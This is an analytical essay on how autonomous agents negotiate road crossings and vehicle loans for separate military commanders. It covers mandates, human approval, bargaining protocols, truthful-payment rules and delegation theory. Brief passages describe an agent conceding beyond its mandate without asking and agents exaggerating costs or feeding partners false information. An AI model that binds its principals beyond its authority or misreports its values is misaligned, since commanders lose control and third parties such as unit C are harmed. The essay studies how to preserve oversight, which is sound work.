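# Control and responsibility when autonomous agents negotiate routes and availability for different commanders

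## Two commanders, two agents and one bridge

When two military units need the same road or vehicle, their commanders or staffs usually settle the matter by radio, or a common superior decides for them. Each commander can instead use an agent, a program that negotiates with the other unit's program and commits its own unit to the outcome, sometimes before either commander has seen the terms. It is then unclear how much control each commander keeps over the agreement, and who is responsible for it when no human approved it.

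Armed forces have practical reasons to want machines that can act without a human operator. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that terrain or enemy jamming can cut the radio link, events can move too fast for remote control, and a force may have more machines than people to steer them. Machines that also coordinate with one another are harder to govern. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists autonomous coordination among the capabilities that lead to control failures existing safety frameworks do not address.

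### The bridge

Suppose a medical column, A, and an engineer column, B, both reach a single-lane bridge at 10:00. The first to cross blocks the bridge for 20 minutes, and the other can wait or take a detour. A also owns a carrier vehicle that B needs at noon, so the two agents have something to trade besides the order of crossing. Points measure each column's gain or loss from each outcome on a common scale.

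| | Medical column A | Engineer column B |
|---|---|---|
| Each minute of delay | costs 3 points | costs 1 point |
| The detour | adds 35 minutes | adds 15 minutes |
| A's loan of the carrier to B | costs 10 points | is worth 30 points |

B's agent may accept up to 10 minutes of delay on its own. For anything longer, it must ask B's commander, who takes 12 minutes to answer while both columns wait at the bridge. A third unit, C, takes no part in the talks but will be harmed if the engineers are 15 minutes late. B's agent has no information about C.

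Going by the points alone, the medical column should cross at once, and the engineers should drive round and get the carrier in compensation. That arrangement delays B by a quarter of an hour, which is more than its agent may concede, and this delay is what harms C.

### Terms

An *agent* is software, or a vehicle run by software, that acts for a person without getting approval for each step. That person is the agent's *principal*, here usually a commander. Both terms come from agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others.

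The *mandate* is what the agent may agree to on its own, including the points on which it must ask first. The *reservation value* is the worst terms the principal would accept rather than have no agreement. The two can differ. If B could otherwise cross first without delay, and ignoring C, a loan worth 30 points would make up for as much as 30 minutes of lateness, but B's agent may concede only 10. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain on behalf of individuals, scores the two separately. An agent breaches its duty of loyalty if it binds the principal to terms worse than the principal's limit, and its duty of obedience if it takes a binding step beyond its authority. So if B's agent accepted a 15-minute delay in exchange for the carrier without asking, it would disobey its commander but still serve that commander's interest, as measured by the points. The benchmark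 also records how often agents reach agreement, but that rate doesn't measure any of the duties, since the correct outcome is sometimes no agreement.

Commanders do not put everything they want into numbers. *Commander's intent* is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. *Coalition Agents Experiment*, an account by Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues of a project that built software agents for a multinational force, describes how the commander issues clear intent, then delegates control and leaves subordinates room for initiative. "Reach the site before C needs you" is intent, and "concede no more than ten minutes" is a limit. Unlike a subordinate who knows the intent, an agent that has only the number cannot work out when the limit has stopped making sense.

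Human control over an agent also differs by timing. *Prior control* means giving orders, setting limits and choosing settings before the situation arises, as with B's ten-minute limit. *Real-time control* means approving, changing or stopping an action as the situation unfolds, as with the answer that takes twelve minutes. A *transfer of control* happens when the agent stops and hands the decision to its commander, or the commander hands a decision to the agent. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a commander who decides early has time to deliberate but knows less about the situation, while one who decides on the spot knows more but may have no time to think. *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), a report from NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), also sorts control by timing, by whether people act on the system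 directly or indirectly, and by whether one person holds it or several, as at the bridge, where the two commanders may never speak to each other.

*Meaningful human control* is the requirement that humans have enough information, time and influence over a system to be responsible for what it does. The term belongs to the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for delegates to arms-control talks in Geneva, starts from the premise that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The same seems true of an "accept" button. If B's commander approves the detour based on a one-line message that leaves out C, it is doubtful that a human has controlled the agreement. Van Diggelen and colleagues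 extend the requirement to any decision that affects human values such as safety or physical integrity, which surely includes a decision to hold up a medical column.

### Partners with separate commanders

Much of the research on keeping AI systems under control has considered one human and one machine. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research on preventing AI from causing human extinction, provides terms for cases with more humans or more machines. In single/multi delegation, one human stakeholder hands tasks to several AI systems. In multi/multi delegation, several stakeholders hand tasks to several systems, as in the bridge case.

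The distinction matters because a commander who runs every vehicle at the crossing can rank them. Machines under a single owner can still conflict. In *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson construct a scenario in which one person managing several robots faces a problem structured like a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's individually best choice leaves all of them worse off. But that person has authority over every robot and can change what each one does. B's commander, by contrast, can change the settings of B's agent but has no access to A's.

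Two commanders may count as one stakeholder or as two. *ARCHES* treats an institution as a single stakeholder if it is aligned and organised enough for an AI system to model it as one person, but does not settle when that condition holds. Two columns of the same brigade, whose commander has already ruled that medical traffic goes first, come close to meeting it. Columns from two countries may not. In the coalition that Allsopp and colleagues use as their test case, no country owns any part of the formal chain of command, and each country also keeps its own command structure. Two column commanders in such a force can formally share a superior and still answer to different governments.

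A and B serve the same operation, a long wait for the medical column is bad for both, and each commander would probably give up something to spare the other a serious harm. Enemies who negotiate a truce or a prisoner exchange also lack a common superior, but each can usually gain from the other's loss in a way that A and B cannot. Honest disclosure is therefore a more reasonable policy for A and B than for enemies, though partners have reasons for caution too. Allsopp and colleagues write of "semi-trusted" software from coalition partners, and in their fictional scenario one coalition member feeds the others false information to shift a peacekeeping operation away from the ground where that member wants to fight.

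### Four dilemmas

B's commander has to choose how wide to make the mandate. At ten minutes, the agent must turn down the detour, and with it a trade (the crossing for the carrier) that both columns would prefer to letting the engineers go first. At twenty minutes, the agent can and will make that trade, with no sign that C is about to suffer. A commander with C in mind would not have chosen that agreement. Widening the mandate therefore allows good agreements that a narrow one would block, but also some that no commander would have picked.

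Writing C into the mandate covers only the needs the commander foresees. C's need may have arisen at 9:50, after the orders went out, and control set in advance always relies on older information. The ten-minute limit does protect C, whether or not anyone meant it to. But a staff officer who reviews a week of refused trades and finds the limit too cautious cannot tell from the limit itself that it was protecting a third unit.

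B's agent could ask its commander to approve the detour, but the answer takes 12 minutes, and by then B has already lost more than the 10 minutes its agent was allowed to concede. If the commander says yes, the engineers then take a 15-minute detour and arrive 27 minutes late. The wait also delays the medical column, which incurs 36 points at its higher rate even though A has no part in the exchange between B's agent and B's commander. Had the agents discovered the conflict at 9:45, the answer would have come before either column reached the bridge, and asking would have caused almost no delay. The dilemma is hardest to avoid for units that learn of each other late or have slow communications, which are conditions under which a commander is most likely to want an agent.

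Approving an agent's actions takes a commander's attention as well as time. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers carry out a search-and-rescue mission with robots in virtual reality. Several said that human control was important but should not add to their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robot's activities. This was an early design exercise in which soldiers worked with robots on their own team, so it is weak evidence about commanders whose agents negotiate with outsiders. Questions from a negotiating agent would probably be harder to answer, because the commander has to consider the other side's offer as well as the situation on the ground.

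A commander's power to cancel creates a different problem because the two sides deliver at different times. B gives up the bridge at 10:00 but doesn't receive the carrier until noon, so for two hours A's commander has the benefit of the deal and can still back out. Work on AI safety generally treats such a power as something to preserve. *ARCHES*, for example, defines control as the human ability to retain or regain control of a situation when the normal means of instruction fail, and describes the channel for it as one that can override every other. This is hard to object to when there is one owner and one machine, but in a bargain the other side also has to take the override into account. If B could otherwise cross first, the detour is worth 15 points of delay only if the carrier is more likely than not to arrive, and a sensible agent for B will refuse if it thinks the chance is lower.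 A's medical column then loses the early crossing because of a power its commander might never have used. But if the commander gives up that power, A cannot keep the carrier when new casualties come in at 11:30.

The last dilemma is that neither commander alone controls the result. Suppose B's commander, tired of refused trades, raises the limit to 20 minutes. The engineers may then lose no time, 15 minutes or 20, depending on what A's agent demands and offers, which in turn depends on settings that A's commander chose for A's reasons. C can come to harm even if both commanders set limits that were sensible given what they knew and both agents kept to them.

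Even without agents, one person seldom makes a military decision alone. Van Diggelen and colleagues stress that modern command has no single decision maker, and cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war. But those stages run down one chain of command, in which each order refines or redirects an earlier one. At the bridge, two chains meet side by side, and nothing A's commander orders refines B's orders.

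How worrying this is depends partly on what other means of coordination exist. *ARCHES* describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view, though it is about far larger dangers than a blocked bridge. On the optimistic view, people whose individual systems work well can coordinate their use by ordinary means, as governments did when they banned ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. The example for the pessimistic view is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which *ARCHES* attributes to the trading algorithms of competing owners. Two columns in one force are better placed than rival traders, because a common superior can set a rule in advance that medical traffic always crosses first. That rule would settle the dispute over the bridge immediately, but unless the superior knew about C when writing it, it would also make the engineers at least 15 minutes late and so harm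 C.

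## How agents agree on routes and vehicles

A standing rule such as "medical traffic first" needs no negotiation, and it works as long as its ranking matches how much harm delay would do to the units that meet. When the medical column is driving back empty and the engineers are urgently needed, the rule puts the wrong column first, and two agents that compared the harm could do better. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (Romani de Oliveira, Pinto Neto and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea of the difference by comparing fixed right-of-way rules, negotiation between aircraft and a central plan in simulated air traffic. The central plan added the least distance to the flights, negotiation added more, and the fixed rules added the most. Only the fixed rules ever sent aircraft round in endless loops or, with four aircraft, let them come too close. But all of these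 aircraft cooperated, whereas at the bridge each agent serves its own commander.

### The possible agreements

If A crosses first, the total loss is 15 points, because B takes the 15-minute detour rather than wait 20 minutes. If B crosses first, the total loss is 60 points, because A waits 20 minutes at 3 points a minute rather than lose 105 points on the detour. In either case, the loan adds a net gain of 20 points, since the carrier is worth 30 points to B and A loses only 10 by lending it.

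| Agreement | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B crosses first, no loan | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| B crosses first, A lends the carrier | −70 | +30 | −40 |
| A crosses first, no loan | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| A crosses first, A lends the carrier | −10 | +15 | +5 |

Suppose B will cross first if the talks fail. B then has no reason to give way for nothing, since it would lose 15 points. If A lends the carrier in return, A ends up 50 points better off than if B had crossed first, and B ends up 15 points better off. The carrier compensates B, as money would in a commercial deal. The table leaves out C's losses.

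### Announce, bid, award

The contract net is one of the oldest protocols for dividing work between programs. Smith (1980) demonstrated it in *The Contract Net Protocol* on a simulated network of sensors and processors that mapped vehicle traffic. The program that assigns a task is the manager, and the one that carries it out is the contractor. Any program can take either role, or both at once for different tasks.

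The protocol fits the carrier case better than the crossing case, because B has a job to be done and is looking for someone with a vehicle. B's agent broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the job, the conditions a bidder must meet (a free carrier in the area), the details a bid must give (position, capacity, price) and a deadline. Every agent that receives the announcement checks whether it qualifies, ranks the job against others on offer and decides whether to bid. A's agent offers its carrier for 10 points. B's agent ranks the bids and awards the job to the best bidder, which it may do before the deadline if a bid is already good enough.

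Smith's programs all worked towards one goal and had no reason to misstate anything. Sandholm (1993) extended the protocol to dispatch centres of different companies, which traded deliveries for payment. Each centre calculated how much a delivery would add to its costs and bid that amount. The lowest bidder got the job if the centre offering it would save more than it paid. The trading cut transport costs considerably in a test with a week of real data from five Finnish centres, three owned by one company and two by another.

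The price in that test was halfway between the manager's maximum and the contractor's bid. For the carrier, with a maximum of 30 points and a bid of 10, that would be 20. B's agent could lower the price to 13 by announcing a maximum of 16, and A's agent could raise it by bidding above its real cost. Sandholm's agents did neither, so the savings show what trading can achieve when agents price honestly.

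Bids in this system were binding, which caused problems even when centres were honest. A centre could have several bids open at once, and winning one job could make another unprofitable, but the centre still had to accept the second job if it was awarded. Sandholm describes a safe policy, which prices each bid for the worst combination of pending awards, and a riskier one that speeds up the negotiations. Under the riskier policy, centres did take on some unprofitable jobs. A commander whose agent makes several offers at once faces the same risk.

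Jobs can also depend on one another. Two deliveries may be worth trading as a pair even if no one would trade either alone, so Sandholm's system could bundle them. The crossing and the carrier also need to be negotiated together, because B would never give up the crossing if they were negotiated one at a time.

### Offer and counter-offer

Under the alternating offers protocol, an agent can make a proposal, accept the other side's last proposal or end the talks. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*, call it the most common protocol for automated negotiation. At the bridge, B's agent might open by asking to cross first and borrow the carrier. A's agent refuses, because that is worse for A than letting B cross first and keeping the carrier. It proposes that A cross first and keep the carrier, and B's agent refuses. Of the four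 agreements in the table, only the last is better for both columns than B crossing first with no loan.

The terms of that agreement can still vary, for example in how long B keeps the carrier. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) worked out how two rational players divide a gain when they take turns making offers and lose something each round. If each player loses a fixed amount per round, the player who loses less takes the whole gain when it proposes first. When the player who loses more proposes first, it gets only the amount that the other player loses in one round.

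Suppose each round takes a minute, both columns wait during it, and they can divide their joint gain of 65 points as they like. A loses 3 points a minute and B loses 1. If A's agent proposes first, A keeps 1 point of the 65, and if B's agent proposes first, A keeps none. The split is less extreme if waiting instead shrinks the gain by a percentage each round. The first proposer then receives a share of (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the fractions of the gain's value that the first proposer and the other side retain after each round. If A retains 97 per cent and B 99 per cent, A gets about a quarter of the gain by proposing first. Faster messages barely change this, because the split depends mainly on the ratio between the two rates of loss. The column that loses more by waiting still crosses first, but the other column receives most of the joint gain.

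Rubinstein's players know each other's costs. Agents that don't may exchange proposals for a long time before finding that no agreement is possible, which uses up radio bandwidth. In work sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, Vente and colleagues let agents attach a constraint to an offer, such as "nothing that delays B by more than ten minutes". They simulated just over a million negotiations, with and without this option. Stating constraints reduced the number of messages, especially where no agreement was possible, and did not make the agreements worse. But the simulated agents either picked acceptable offers at random or started with their favourite and worked down, and none used the other side's stated limit to bargain harder. A real opponent that knew B would accept a ten-minute delay would have little reason to propose a shorter one.

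### Paying for the crossing

Now suppose that only B's side knows how many points B loses per minute of delay. Each agent reports its loss per minute to a neutral program, which picks the order with the lowest total loss. If B's agent reports more than 4 points a minute, B appears to lose more from the 15-minute detour than the 60 points A would lose by waiting, so the program sends B first. B actually saves 15 points, while A loses 60. This can happen because B's side lies or because its staff sincerely overrates its own mission.

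A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment removes the incentive to exaggerate by making the winner pay the cost it imposes on the other side. If both agents report truthfully, A crosses first and pays 15 points, the cost of B's detour. A avoids a loss of 60 points, so it is 45 points better off. If B's agent exaggerates by reporting 5 points a minute, B wins the crossing but pays 60 points to save 15, leaving it 45 points worse off.

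No other false report would serve B better than a truthful one. B's payment depends only on A's report, and B's report determines only whether B wins. Winning benefits B exactly when the crossing is worth more to B than to A, and a truthful report makes B win in just those cases.

The 15 points that A pays cannot go to B, because B's agent could then report 3.9 points a minute, lose on purpose and collect 58.5 points. Someone else has to hold the payments, perhaps a headquarters that gives each unit a monthly budget of points. The points must also be scarce enough for commanders to care about losing them. Since the payment covers only costs that a participant reports, neither column pays for harming C.

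### What no protocol can guarantee

If B already has the right to cross first, B must agree to sell its place and A must agree to buy it. To keep both reports truthful, the same payment rule charges A the 15 points that B loses and pays B the 60 points that A gains, so someone outside the deal has to supply the missing 45.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that a cleverer protocol cannot get round this problem. Their theorem covers one seller with a single indivisible object and one buyer, under these assumptions:

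- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself, and sees the other's value as a random draw that is independent of its own.
- Every value within each side's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a trade makes sense.
- Both sides care only about their expected gain, counted as money plus the value of the object.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part.
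- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the object changes hands if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does. This holds for every bargaining game, including alternating offers and contract nets, because any game in which both sides play their best strategies has an equivalent procedure in which both report their values honestly. Making the agents more intelligent therefore does not help.

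Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated how much is lost in a simple case. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. Seven in sixteen worthwhile trades then fail, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so only about 16 per cent of the total possible gain is lost. To make every worthwhile trade happen, an outsider would have to add at least 1/6 on average, which is as much as the trades would bring in.

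The theorem rules out a guarantee that two agents with private costs, each free to refuse, will always find the right order of crossing, but they could still find it at this bridge. If each column's value for crossing first could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 points, the best procedure would need a gap of 25 points between the two values. Here the values are 60 and 15, a gap of 45. Failures would come in close cases, where the wrong order does less damage.

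Armed forces can also avoid some of the theorem's assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier work found procedures that are efficient and need no subsidy but leave some participants expecting to lose. A brigade commander can order two columns to use such a procedure, while contingents from two countries could refuse. The theorem also fails if only a few values are possible. In their example, the object is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4 to the seller, and 0 or 3 to the buyer, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade and no others. A force that sorted its columns into a few urgency classes might be able to set a price in the same way.

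The original theorem does not cover cases with two objects, such as the bridge and the carrier. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the analysis to two different assets. When each side owns one, as B holds the crossing and A the carrier, full efficiency is possible if the assets are complements, worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and impossible if they are substitutes, worth less than that sum. In the table, the two together are worth exactly the sum, so the bridge example falls between the two cases. If B could use the carrier fully only by arriving on time, the assets would be complements for B, but the result requires them to be complements for both sides. The model also lets the parties pay each other in money, and the columns have none.

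### Negotiation under an overseer

A superior can also influence the bargaining without dictating the outcome. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this and tests it on air traffic. The method builds on an existing protocol, the trading auction for consensus, in which agents use tokens to persuade one another.

Each agent in turn names the option that is currently best for it, counting both the direct cost and the tokens it would pay or receive. When an agent names an option, it raises the amount it will pay the others if they all adopt that option. Its favourite therefore becomes more expensive for it and more attractive to the rest. The agents stop when they all name the same option, or when the remaining options are worth nearly the same to them. If the choices start to repeat, they continue with smaller payments.

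Suppose that at the bridge a token is worth one point and each choice adds one token to the payment. After about eight turns each, B's agent does better to let A cross and receive about eight tokens than to keep insisting and pay about eight. B still ends up roughly seven points worse off than if it had just driven across. A commander who already had the right to cross first would not join such an auction voluntarily.

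Im and colleagues add a central authority that works in rounds. Each agent proposes an option, the agents bargain over the proposals with tokens, and the authority checks whether any agent has spent more than its reserve. If none has, the agreement stands. Otherwise, the authority gives more weight to the costs of the agents that overspent and starts a new round. In the first round, each agent proposes the option with the lowest cost to itself. In later rounds, it must propose the option with the best combined score, which is its own cost plus the weighted costs of all the agents. The weighted part counts for more each round.

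The authority controls the pace through a "tax parameter", κ, which sets the value of a token to an agent at 1 divided by κ times the agent's reserve. Despite its name, the parameter does not collect anything. A high κ makes tokens less valuable, so agents need more of them to persuade the others, and they overspend more often. This leads to more rounds and gives the authority's weights more influence.

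Im and colleagues prove that the process always ends. Their limit on the number of rounds is κ times the largest difference that the choice of option can make to any one agent. For the order of crossing, that difference is 60 points, so a κ of 0.1 would give at most six rounds. The proof drops a term at one step. The step can be repaired because every proposal is some agent's best choice, but the repair doubles the limit.

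The guarantee about efficiency is much weaker. Im and colleagues bound how far the agreement can fall short of the lowest possible total cost. Part of that bound shrinks over the rounds, but the rest depends on how unequal the authority's weights are and can remain large. Without assumptions about the weights, the bound for three agents is more than four times the largest difference for one agent. Their combined loss can never exceed three times that difference, so this version of the bound guarantees nothing. The evidence for better outcomes therefore comes from the simulation.

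That simulation adapts a US programme for rerouting flights around congestion. Airlines submit alternative routes, and a central command assigns one to each flight. In the simulation, the control centres for Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta negotiate the assignments instead, and each tries to reduce congestion in its own airspace. They choose one of five routes for each of 30 flights. Im and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with different token reserves and values of κ.

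When tokens were valuable, 98.44 per cent of trials ended after one round, so the authority's weights were almost never used. When tokens had little value, trials usually took several rounds. Of these trials, 90.28 per cent ended with a lower total cost than after the first round, and 79.08 per cent ended with a more equal distribution of costs. At high κ the results were close to those of a central optimiser. Majority voting did worst, and serving flights in order of departure did about as well as negotiation at low κ.

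Choosing the option with the lowest total cost for the whole system from the agents' first proposals did no better than negotiation at low κ. The later gains therefore came mostly from the new proposals that the authority's weights produced, and token trading alone would not have achieved them. All 10,000 trials used the same flights and routes, so they show how the method responds to its settings in one traffic situation but give little evidence of how it would perform in others. The median computing time was 4 seconds, excluding communication delays, and almost all of it was spent generating proposals.

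At the bridge, the authority would be a headquarters above both columns. It would exercise prior control by setting the token reserves, κ and the formula for scoring proposals. After that, the weights change automatically, and neither the headquarters nor the commanders approve the final agreement. Each commander can still restrict what their agent proposes, as B does with the ten-minute limit, and the agents still choose among the proposals by trading. But the more rounds the agents need, the less those proposals reflect what either commander wanted.

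The method also does not address exaggeration, because Im and colleagues assume that the agents follow the rules and that the authority can calculate each agent's costs from shared data. That is plausible for air traffic, where congestion can be measured, but less so for the urgency of a military mission. The weights cover only the agents that take part, so the headquarters would have to know about C and add its costs to the score.

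### What bids reveal

Agents cannot bargain without disclosing something about their units. In Smith's sensor example, a bid gives the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. A's bid for the carrier job would likewise reveal to B where A's vehicle is and that A can spare it at noon. Every unit that receives B's announcement learns that the engineers are short of a vehicle. A unit can even disclose something by not bidding. If it normally bids for transport jobs and then stops, its vehicles are probably busy.

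Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005) found in *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)* that agents that negotiate among themselves do not necessarily disclose less than units that send their full schedules to a central planner. They had three software assistants schedule two meetings while each tried to hide how much its user valued each free time slot. They measured how far the other assistants could narrow down those values from the messages, on a scale from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (everyone knows everything).

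When one of three assistants acts as the central scheduler, the other two reveal everything to it and nothing to each other, so the average privacy loss is one third. OptAPO, a distributed method in which neighbours begin by exchanging their constraints, lost at least two thirds. SynchBB, another distributed method, passes running cost totals up and down a chain of agents, and lost between 0.45 and 0.9 on all but one of six measures. An agent that receives a total can infer private information by subtracting the parts it already knows.

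A follow-up by some of the same researchers was more favourable to distributed scheduling. In *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms*, Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues (2005) tested newer methods and found that two, Adopt and DPOP, generally lost much less privacy than a central scheduler. Adopt's messages follow no fixed order, so a recipient often cannot tell whose costs a total includes. In one scenario, Adopt's privacy loss was 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the central scheduler, but it rose to 0.28 if recipients knew whose costs they were seeing. These figures also assume that recipients make fairly simple deductions. When the researchers checked every combination of private values that could have produced DPOP's messages, DPOP lost at least as much privacy as the central scheduler.

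These averages don't show who learns what. A central scheduler learns everything, and no agent in the distributed methods learned as much. But the agents lost different amounts of privacy, from the one at the top of the chain, which revealed nothing, to the one at the bottom, which revealed the most. Maheswaran and colleagues also count a disclosure the same whoever receives it, but a commander would care who did. Two columns of one brigade may not mind if brigade headquarters knows both their schedules. Columns from different countries may have no headquarters they both trust with that information, so they may prefer to bargain directly even if they reveal more in total.

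The overseen token auction hides the value of a token from the other agents, but the authority can calculate it from κ and the reserves. Im and colleagues warn that the changing weights may also leak it to the other agents over several rounds. Adopt protects agents' costs by mixing several together, but this would give A and B little protection at the bridge, because with only two parties, each could subtract its own cost from a total to find the other's.

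## What theory says about limiting a delegated negotiator

Whatever protocol the agents use, B's commander has to set the mandate before anyone knows which column will arrive at the bridge or what it will offer. Economists call this the delegation problem, in which the principal cannot pay or fine the agent for its choices and can only restrict its options.

### How wide a range to allow

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, reduces the problem to one formula. The principal picks the set of options *D* that maximises

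E[*u*ₚ(*y*(θ), θ)], where *y*(θ) is the option in *D* with the highest *u*ₐ(*y*, θ).

θ stands for the facts only the agent will know, *u*ₚ is the value of an outcome to the principal, and *u*ₐ is the agent's own score for it. E is the average over the situations the principal thinks possible. A wide *D* lets the agent use more of what it knows, but also lets any difference between the two scores affect the outcome more. Software has no interests of its own, but its scoring formula can leave out something its commander cares about. Because the formula for B's agent leaves out C, the agent will tend to concede too much delay.

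Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the main results back to Holmström, who proved in 1977 that a continuous range is the best mandate under three assumptions: all situations are equally likely, the damage grows with the square of the error, and the agent always errs by the same amount in the same direction. They also show that the range should be capped at the concession the principal would choose if told only that the agent had reached the cap.

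Suppose the right concession for B could be anything from 0 to 20 minutes, and without a cap the agent would always concede *b* minutes too many. With a cap of *c*, the agent hits the cap whenever the right concession is at least *c* − *b*. The average right concession in those cases is (*c* − *b* + 20)/2, and setting this equal to *c* gives a cap of 20 − *b*.

| Agent's excess | Best cap | Average squared error with no cap | With the best cap | With a fixed 10 minutes |
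|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 | 11.7 | 33.3 |
| 8 minutes | 12 minutes | 64 | 29.9 | 33.3 |

The best cap falls as agent and principal diverge, and so does the benefit of delegating. When the excess is 10 minutes, the best cap is also 10 minutes and the agent always concedes the full amount, so the commander could just as well fix the concession in advance. On these assumptions, B's ten-minute limit suits an agent whose judgement is no improvement on a fixed concession.

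A range is not always the best mandate. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the general conditions and showed that a range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. If the size of the agent's error varies strongly with the situation, the best mandate can shrink to two permitted options. Ball and Gao credit this result to *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991). At the bridge, the possible delays for B are in any case only 0, 15 and 20 minutes, so a ten-minute limit has the same effect as an order never to give way. B's commander may not have realised this when setting the limit.

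All this assumes that the agent already has the relevant facts. In Ball and Gao's own model, the agent has to make an effort to get them, and the principal cannot see whether it did. The best mandate may then forbid the middling choice that an uninformed agent would fall back on, so that the agent does worse if it stays uninformed. A slightly biased agent can be more useful than an unbiased one, because the principal loses less by penalising its ignorance. This matters less for software, since B's commander can order the agent to check which units depend on the engineers, then read the log to confirm that it did.

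The formula also needs probabilities, which a commander may not have. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) instead looks for the mandate with the best worst-case outcome. In one setting, that mandate is a single fixed action halfway between the principal's lowest and highest ideal actions. For a range of 0 to 20 minutes, that is 10 minutes, so extreme caution could also explain B's limit. In another setting, the agent can keep its freedom over part of the range without worsening the worst case.

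B's agent also has to get another party to agree. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025) analyses a delegate who offers a third party a menu of deals, while the principal can only restrict which menus the delegate may offer. In one example, a purchasing division is too free with its organisation's money, and the best rule gives it full freedom below a cap. Under further assumptions about the supplier's costs, a maximum price for each quantity is enough. B's commander could limit delay in the same way, for example to 5 minutes for nothing in return and 20 minutes for the carrier. This would let the agent make the trade that a flat ten-minute limit blocks, but it would not help C.

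Thereze and Vaidya also show that a common superior can lose efficiency by letting one side make the offers. If two parties jointly own an asset, a central mechanism that takes reports from both can give it to whoever values it most, provided their shares are similar enough. Delegated bargaining can never guarantee this, however the shares are split. The delegate's menu reveals what the delegate knows, so the other party must be willing to deal honestly even after learning it, which is a stricter condition than the central mechanism has to meet. If neither party owns the asset beforehand, delegation does as well as the central mechanism. It may therefore matter whether a brigade treats a free bridge as belonging to nobody or to both columns equally.

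### Three mandates at the bridge

B's commander can tell the agent to refuse any delay over ten minutes, ask about it, or accept it. The table counts only the losses from delay, leaving out the carrier for now, and assumes the commander says yes when asked.

| Mandate | Waiting for the answer | Order of crossing | Total cost | B's lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 minutes |
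| Ask | 12 × 4 = 48 | 15 | 63 | 27 minutes |
| Accept | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 minutes |

While B's agent waits for an answer, the two columns together lose 4 points a minute. Asking therefore loses 4*t* + 15 points if the answer takes *t* minutes, and refusing loses 60. The losses are equal when *t* is 45/4, or 11.25 minutes. B's commander takes 12 minutes to answer, so asking loses slightly more than refusing.

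An agent has no reason to ask a commander who always says yes. If the answer is no, the columns have waited without benefit and the total is 108 points. If the probability of a yes is *p*, asking is better than refusing only when the answer takes less than 11.25 × *p* minutes. For a commander who approves half of all requests, the limit is about 5.6 minutes.

If the deal includes the loan of the carrier, it is worth another 20 points to the columns together. Asking then loses 43 points and becomes better than refusing, even with a 12-minute wait, and the break-even time rises to 16.25 minutes. So no single rule about when to ask will suit every offer, but an agent that roughly knows its commander's response time and approval rate could calculate when asking is worth the wait.

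The mandate that loses the fewest points in the table is also the one that harms C without anyone having considered that harm. Suppose C needs the engineers on one day in ten and then loses 300 points if they are 15 minutes late. Suppose also that B's commander always knows which days these are and, if asked, refuses the detour on them. Leaving the carrier out again, the average loss is 15 + 30 = 45 points for accepting and 60 for refusing. For asking, it is 67.5 points if the answer takes 12 minutes and 39.5 if it takes 5. Asking becomes the best of the three once the answer takes less than about six minutes, but it protects C only if the commander knows about C.

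### Ask, postpone, then act

An agent can switch between asking a human and deciding alone. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, proposed *transfer-of-control strategies* after simpler rules for handing over decisions had failed in an office system. Each strategy is a planned sequence of steps that either give the decision to a human or an agent, or change the arrangements with the rest of the team to gain time. They write H(5)A for "give the human five minutes, then let the agent decide", and D for a postponement.

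To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each. If the agent asks a human and takes the decision back at time *T*, this is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*ₐ(*T*) − *W*(*T*)].

*P*(*t*) is the probability density of the human answering at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that no answer has come by time *T*. *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected quality of the human's decision and the agent's, and *W* is the penalty for having waited that long. The integral covers cases where the human answers in time, and the other term covers cases where the agent has to decide.

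Suppose half of B's requests are approved after four minutes, and the rest get no reply because the radio link is down. If the agent asks, waits four minutes and refuses the detour if no reply has come, the columns lose 31 points when the link works and 76 when it doesn't. The average loss is 53.5 points, compared with 60 for refusing at once. An agent that kept waiting for a reply instead of eventually deciding for itself would hold up both columns until the link returned.

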